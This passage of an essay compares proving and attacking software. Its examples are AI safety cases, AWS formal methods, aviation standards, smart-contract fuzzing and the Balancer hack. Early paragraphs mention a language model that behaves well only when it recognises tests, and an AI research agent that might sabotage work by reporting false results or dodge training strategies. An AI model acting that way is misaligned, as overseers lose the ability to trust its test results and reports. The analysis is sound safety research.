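Neither rule suits every argument. Suppose a claim has two independent legs, and each justifies 90% confidence on its own. Multiplying the two figures gives 81%, which is lower than the confidence either leg justifies alone. If either leg is enough to establish the claim, we should multiply the doubts instead, and confidence rises to 99%. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use, though they had proposed both. They now choose a formula according to how the narrower claims support the broader one. Barrett and colleagues had also noted that an argument with several diverse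 legs might do better than theirs.

It is unclear where an independent second line of evidence about a language model would come from. A proof could cover only the software around the model. Two different kinds of test may not be independent, because a model that recognises tests could behave well in both. Such correlation can undermine a long record of tests without failures.

Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models play the experts who estimate confidence in each component, so that other people can more easily reproduce the probabilities and check the reasoning. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them would be weak evidence. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that people outside the company look for flaws in the case, which seems more likely to expose a mistake that its developers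 share.

Some researchers hope that theorems can support part of a safety case for more capable models. Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute sketched such a case in 2025, based on debate, a training method in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. They argue that the agent is safe to use if it has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest while in use, and the company can tolerate occasional errors.

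The theorems about debate mainly concern the link between skill and honesty. They show that, in idealised games, a judge with limited time can reach correct answers to questions far too hard for the judge alone, as long as both debaters play as well as possible. To apply this to a real agent, developers have to assume that human judges are reliable enough and that a dishonest debater can't win with an argument too tangled to check. They also have to assume that training explores good strategies, an assumption that could fail if the agent deliberately avoided them. Developers would need to measure how well the agent debates, how often it is dishonest in use, and how much harm its errors do.

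The proof and the measurements in this sketch support different steps, so they don't form a two-legged argument. The theorems can't make up for an agent that is a poor debater, and if judges reward dishonest arguments, high debate scores don't fix that.

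## How should a practitioner choose between proving and attacking?

Few organisations have the resources to prove everything about a system, or to attack every part of it as hard as a determined opponent would. In published accounts from cloud computing, aviation and smart contracts, practitioners use both methods but disagree about how much each can do.

### Models, tests and proofs at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs storage and databases across many machines, any of which can fail at any moment. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers there check designs before relying on them. They write the design in TLA+, a mathematical language, and a model checker explores every sequence of events the design allows, looking for one that breaks a required property.

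The engineer who designed the replication system for the DynamoDB database had already tested the code with simulated network failures, run it under heavy load and written informal proofs. A model checker then found a data-loss bug that took at least 35 steps to trigger. Another team had a bug that surfaced only after months of testing. The model checker found it in seconds, then showed that the fix the team had already reviewed didn't work.

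These checks cover only the design. When colleagues asked how they could tell that the code matched the design, the answer was "we do not know". The checker also detects only violations of the properties it is given. In one system it missed a bug that could stop progress, because nobody had included progress among the properties to check.

In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe a wider mix of methods a decade later. A tool introduced in 2023 compares logs from running systems with the formal specification, which helps engineers check that the code follows the design. Simulators control the timing and order of messages, so engineers can replay rare combinations. Engineers also cause faults on purpose, and they ran 733 such experiments on Amazon's shopping site before the 2024 Prime Day sale.

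AWS reserves proofs mainly for critical security boundaries. One example is Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its developers proved security properties of a version written in Dafny, then tested the Rust production version by comparing its answers with the Dafny version's. Confidence in the production version therefore depends on both the proof and the tests.

Both accounts come from people who worked on these systems, and neither compares the results with what ordinary testing would have achieved for the same money.

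### Aviation standards

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, bases its development and checking requirements on how serious a failure would be. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the standard's warning that meeting one of its levels does not give the software a failure rate. IEC 61508, an industrial standard, allows more use of statistics. For its strictest level of continuous operation, an annex lists 3 billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence, the number the 3/*N* bound requires for a rate of one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

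Daniels and Tudor agree with DO-178C. Their example is a program that works 65,535 times and fails the next time because a counter overflows. A long run of successes gives no warning of this failure, because the trials weren't independent.

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal analysis for some of the checks they would otherwise do by testing. They have to justify the method and its assumptions. They still have to run tests on the real hardware, since analyzing the code can't establish that it works with a particular processor.

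### The argument over smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money. Its developers often can't change it after release, so they pay outside firms to look for flaws first. Trail of Bits, one of those firms, sells fuzzing services. Its article *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* argues that fuzzing finds similar bugs with much less skill and time. It notes that complex code may need rewriting before a prover can handle it, in which case the proof covers the rewritten copy. The prover may also run out of time or consider only a few repetitions of a loop.

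To support this, they used a fuzzer to look for two well-known bugs that provers had found in the contracts of MakerDAO and Compound. The fuzzer found both within minutes on an ordinary computer.

The makers of the rival Certora Prover got a very different result. In *fuzz vs fv showdown*, a comparison published alongside a 2024 conference talk, the prover took 36 seconds to find what appears to be the same MakerDAO bug, while a fuzzer on basic settings made over 125 million calls in 13 hours. The bug appears only when someone calls two particular functions out of 17 with matching inputs. Trail of Bits' published test code, *fuzz vs fv*, includes saved inputs that reproduce the bug, so rerunning that code doesn't measure how long a fresh search takes.

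In the same comparison, the prover also took seconds to find a bug that ten hours of fuzzing missed, one that a random 80-bit number would trigger about once in 10<sup>24</sup> tries. But in another example, the prover approved a faulty voting contract because one of its settings assumed there was only one voter. Allowing a second voter exposed the fault, and a third exposed another.

What a fuzzer finds also depends on its settings. In *fuzz-vs-fv*, a practitioner named rappie responded to Certora by finding a Compound bug with a fuzzer, after adding price changes and several simulated users to the tests.

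Everyone in this exchange already knew what the bugs were. Someone who knows what a bug looks like can tune a fuzzer or write a property to catch it, so these results are poor evidence of how well the tools find unknown bugs. The results do show how much the outcome depends on who sets up the tool.

The two camps agree more about the order of work. *Formal Verification vs Fuzzing* (Schaffranek, 2024) summarises a panel with speakers from Certora and Trail of Bits. The panellists advised developers with little time or money to start with fuzzing, and to prove the critical properties once the code is stable. Trail of Bits similarly recommends formal verification only after developers have tested many properties by fuzzing. It estimates that writing good properties is 80% of the work with either tool.

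### The Balancer loss

On 3 November 2025, attackers stole money from Balancer, a set of smart contracts for trading digital currencies from shared pools. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) gave an early estimate of about $128 million. According to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, Balancer later reviewed the attack and put the loss at $121.1 million, of which rescue efforts protected or recovered $45.7 million.

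The software rounded an amount down where it should have rounded up, so a trader could pay slightly too little. The error was normally negligible, but the attackers found conditions in which it wasn't. Four firms had reviewed parts of the code, and three have published accounts of what they checked.

| Check | What it covered | Why the flaw remained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin, two audits, 2021 | Earlier types of pool | Developers added the vulnerable types outside the audits' scope |
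| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | A related type of pool | Reviewers reported the rounding problem but couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it |
| Certora, 2022 | Two proven properties, plus manual review | Neither property limited rounding in individual trades |
| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | The type of pool later attacked | The mathematics library was out of scope |

Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, point out that a comment in the code said there was no rounding error unless a developer replaced a certain function. Nothing enforced that assumption, and the new pool types replaced the function.

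Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists the two properties its engineers had proved. Users' shares never added up to more than the pool's total supply, and nobody could create shares without adding assets. Neither property rules out a series of trades that slowly drains a pool. Certora names two properties that would have exposed the flaw. One is that a trader who swaps one currency for another and back never ends up with more than before. The other is that no operation lowers the value of a share.

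Although the missing property is easy to name after an attack, someone could have written the first of these properties in 2022 without foreseeing how the attack would work, because it doesn't mention rounding. Reviewers had found the flaw's cause four years before the theft. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) explains that the industry didn't consider rounding a major risk in 2021, when the largest thefts had other causes, such as stolen keys.

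All three firms have an interest in stressing what was outside the scope of their work. But they agree on the cause, and each states limits that readers can check against its original report.

### What favours each method

A proof needs an exact property, such as "no series of trades returns more than it started with". "The website doesn't mislead bidders" is not exact enough to prove. Human attackers can work without an exact property, because they can often recognise harm when they cause it.

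The threat model affects this choice. Proof is attractive if attackers keep inventing techniques but their powers stay the same, since it covers every technique those powers allow. If their powers may grow, for example because a new feature lets them borrow money halfway through a trade, an old proof may no longer apply, and people who attack the whole system are more likely to notice.

How much evidence a practitioner needs depends partly on how bad the worst harm could be, and the kind of evidence depends partly on whether anyone can reverse that harm. A bank can often cancel a mistaken payment, so good monitoring may protect its customers better than a proof or another month of adversarial testing. Monitoring alone is weaker when money leaves quickly and can't be recovered. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025)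 reports that the theft took under 30 minutes.

The effort a proof takes varies enormously. The seL4 proof took about 11 person-years. At AWS, engineers learned TLA+ and got useful results in two to three weeks, and the six models that Newcombe and colleagues list were between 102 and 939 lines long. Checking a design can therefore make sense for a team that would never have the time or staff to verify its code.

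Frequent changes to a mechanism make both proving and attacking more work. In a post on its storage service, AWS notes that experts have to write specifications, which must then be updated as the software changes every day. Changes are a bigger problem for statistical testing, because each one normally restarts the count of failure-free hours. Fuzzing is the easiest to keep up to date because a computer can repeat it after every change, but someone still has to update the properties it checks.

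### What a failed search costs an attacker

If skilled testers spend a budget *B* and find no way in, a break probably costs more than *B*. That is reassuring if the prize is smaller than *B* and real attackers search no more efficiently than the testers did. Let *V* be the prize, and suppose that an attacker gets as much from one dollar as the testers get from *e* dollars. Attackers who want a profit have little reason to try if

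$$V < \frac{B}{e}.$$

Suppose the auction house from the first section now runs its sales online and holds $2 million of bidders' deposits. It pays $300,000 for a search that finds no way to steal them. If attackers are twice as efficient as the testers, stealing the deposits would probably cost them more than $150,000. That is very little protection when they could take $2 million. To show by testing alone that a theft would probably cost more than it gains, the auction house would have to spend more than $4 million and still find nothing.

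It could instead limit how much a thief can take. If the software pays out at most $100,000 a day, and staff would notice a theft and stop payments before the next day, a thief can take at most $100,000. The same $300,000 search would then be enough.

A search can also fail through bad luck. Suppose an attacker who spends $150,000 has a 10% chance of finding a flaw. With $2 million to steal, the attempt brings in $200,000 on average, for a profit of $50,000. With the daily limit, it brings in $10,000 on average, for a loss of $140,000.

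The prize can be larger than it looks, because one search may find an attack that works on many systems. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) reports over $125 million in losses across Balancer and other projects that had copied its code. Some attackers also have motives other than money. A rival who wants to ruin the auction house might spend $500,000 to steal $100,000.

Money is also only a rough measure of search effort. Trail of Bits' *Curvance* (2024) describes how engineers testing a lending system ran a second fuzzer, which immediately found a bug that their first had missed. The first fuzzer found it only after they changed a setting. An attacker who happens to choose a better tool can have a much higher *e* than the testers assumed. The checks on attack strength described earlier help in estimating *e*, but the estimate is still a guess.

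### How to word the claims

To support this calculation, a test report should include who attacked, when, with what budget and access, and what they found. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024), which summarizes a review of Balancer's next version, gives the date, the six weeks of effort and all 21 findings. Three were serious flaws that could have let someone drain the system's funds, which is useful evidence that the reviewers could find such flaws.

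The auction house might be tempted to announce: "Independent experts have confirmed that our software is secure." A better version would be:

> From 2 to 27 March 2026, three engineers from an outside firm attacked version 1.4 of our software, at a cost of $300,000. They had the source code and ordinary bidders' accounts, and could see rival bids, but had no staff access. They found two ways to delay a refund, which we fixed in version 1.5. They found no way to lower a price or take another bidder's deposit. They have not tested version 1.5.

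A proof report should give the exact property, the class of attackers, the assumptions and the parts that nobody verified. "Our auction is mathematically proven to be cheat-proof" gives none of these. The auction house could write instead:

> We proved that the pricing code in version 1.5 always charges the winner the second-highest bid. It follows that no bidder who acts alone, under one name, can gain by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them. The proof assumes that the compiler and processor work correctly and that the code receives every genuine bid and no others. It does not cover the website, the payment system or staff who can read or add bids.

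The second version is less impressive, but its list of assumptions and gaps is also a list of things to attack.

### One auction house's choice

Suppose the pricing code and the ledger of deposits come to 400 lines, and the website and its connections to banks come to 50,000. At seL4's rate of about 800 lines per person-year, proving the 400 lines would take half a person-year. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, the proof would cost $150,000, a reasonable price for protecting $2 million. The other 50,000 lines would take more than 60 person-years and cost about $19 million, even if someone could write a specification for them. The rate may not carry over to different software, but the two costs differ so much that the choice doesn't depend on its exact value.

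| Part | Main method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing code and ledger | Proof | Exact properties, few changes, large possible loss |
| Connections to banks | Deliberate faults | Messages can arrive late, twice or never |
| Website and staff access | Hired attackers | Nobody can write a complete specification |
| Live sales | Monitoring and payout limits | Some flaws will survive the other checks |

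The engineers begin by writing down three properties. The price must equal the second-highest bid, and the ledger must always match the money in the bank. They add the third because of cases like Balancer's. No series of deposits, bids and withdrawals may leave a bidder with more money than they deposited minus what they spent.

Next, the engineers fuzz the code for a few days to catch ordinary mistakes and badly worded properties before anyone pays for a proof. The proof then has to rule out the rare faults that fuzzing misses, such as the one at $640 and $639. The engineers put that fault into a copy of the code to check that the verifier rejects it.

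They then attack the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the pricing code receives every genuine bid and no others, so the hired team gets a staff account and tries to read sealed bids, delete one and add a fake one. The engineers make the bank's test system confirm a deposit twice, or after the sale has closed, and check that the ledger stays correct.

After release, a separate program recalculates every price from the stored bids and stops payouts if any price differs. The daily limit of $100,000 is useful only if staff respond in time, so the auction house occasionally triggers a false alarm to see how long they take.

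A year later, the auction house wants to let people bid on pairs of items. This might be a small change to the code, but bidders could now gain by using two names, as Ben did, and the old proof doesn't cover that. The engineers have to choose a new pricing rule or find a way to check identities, then prove and attack the new version before it goes on sale.
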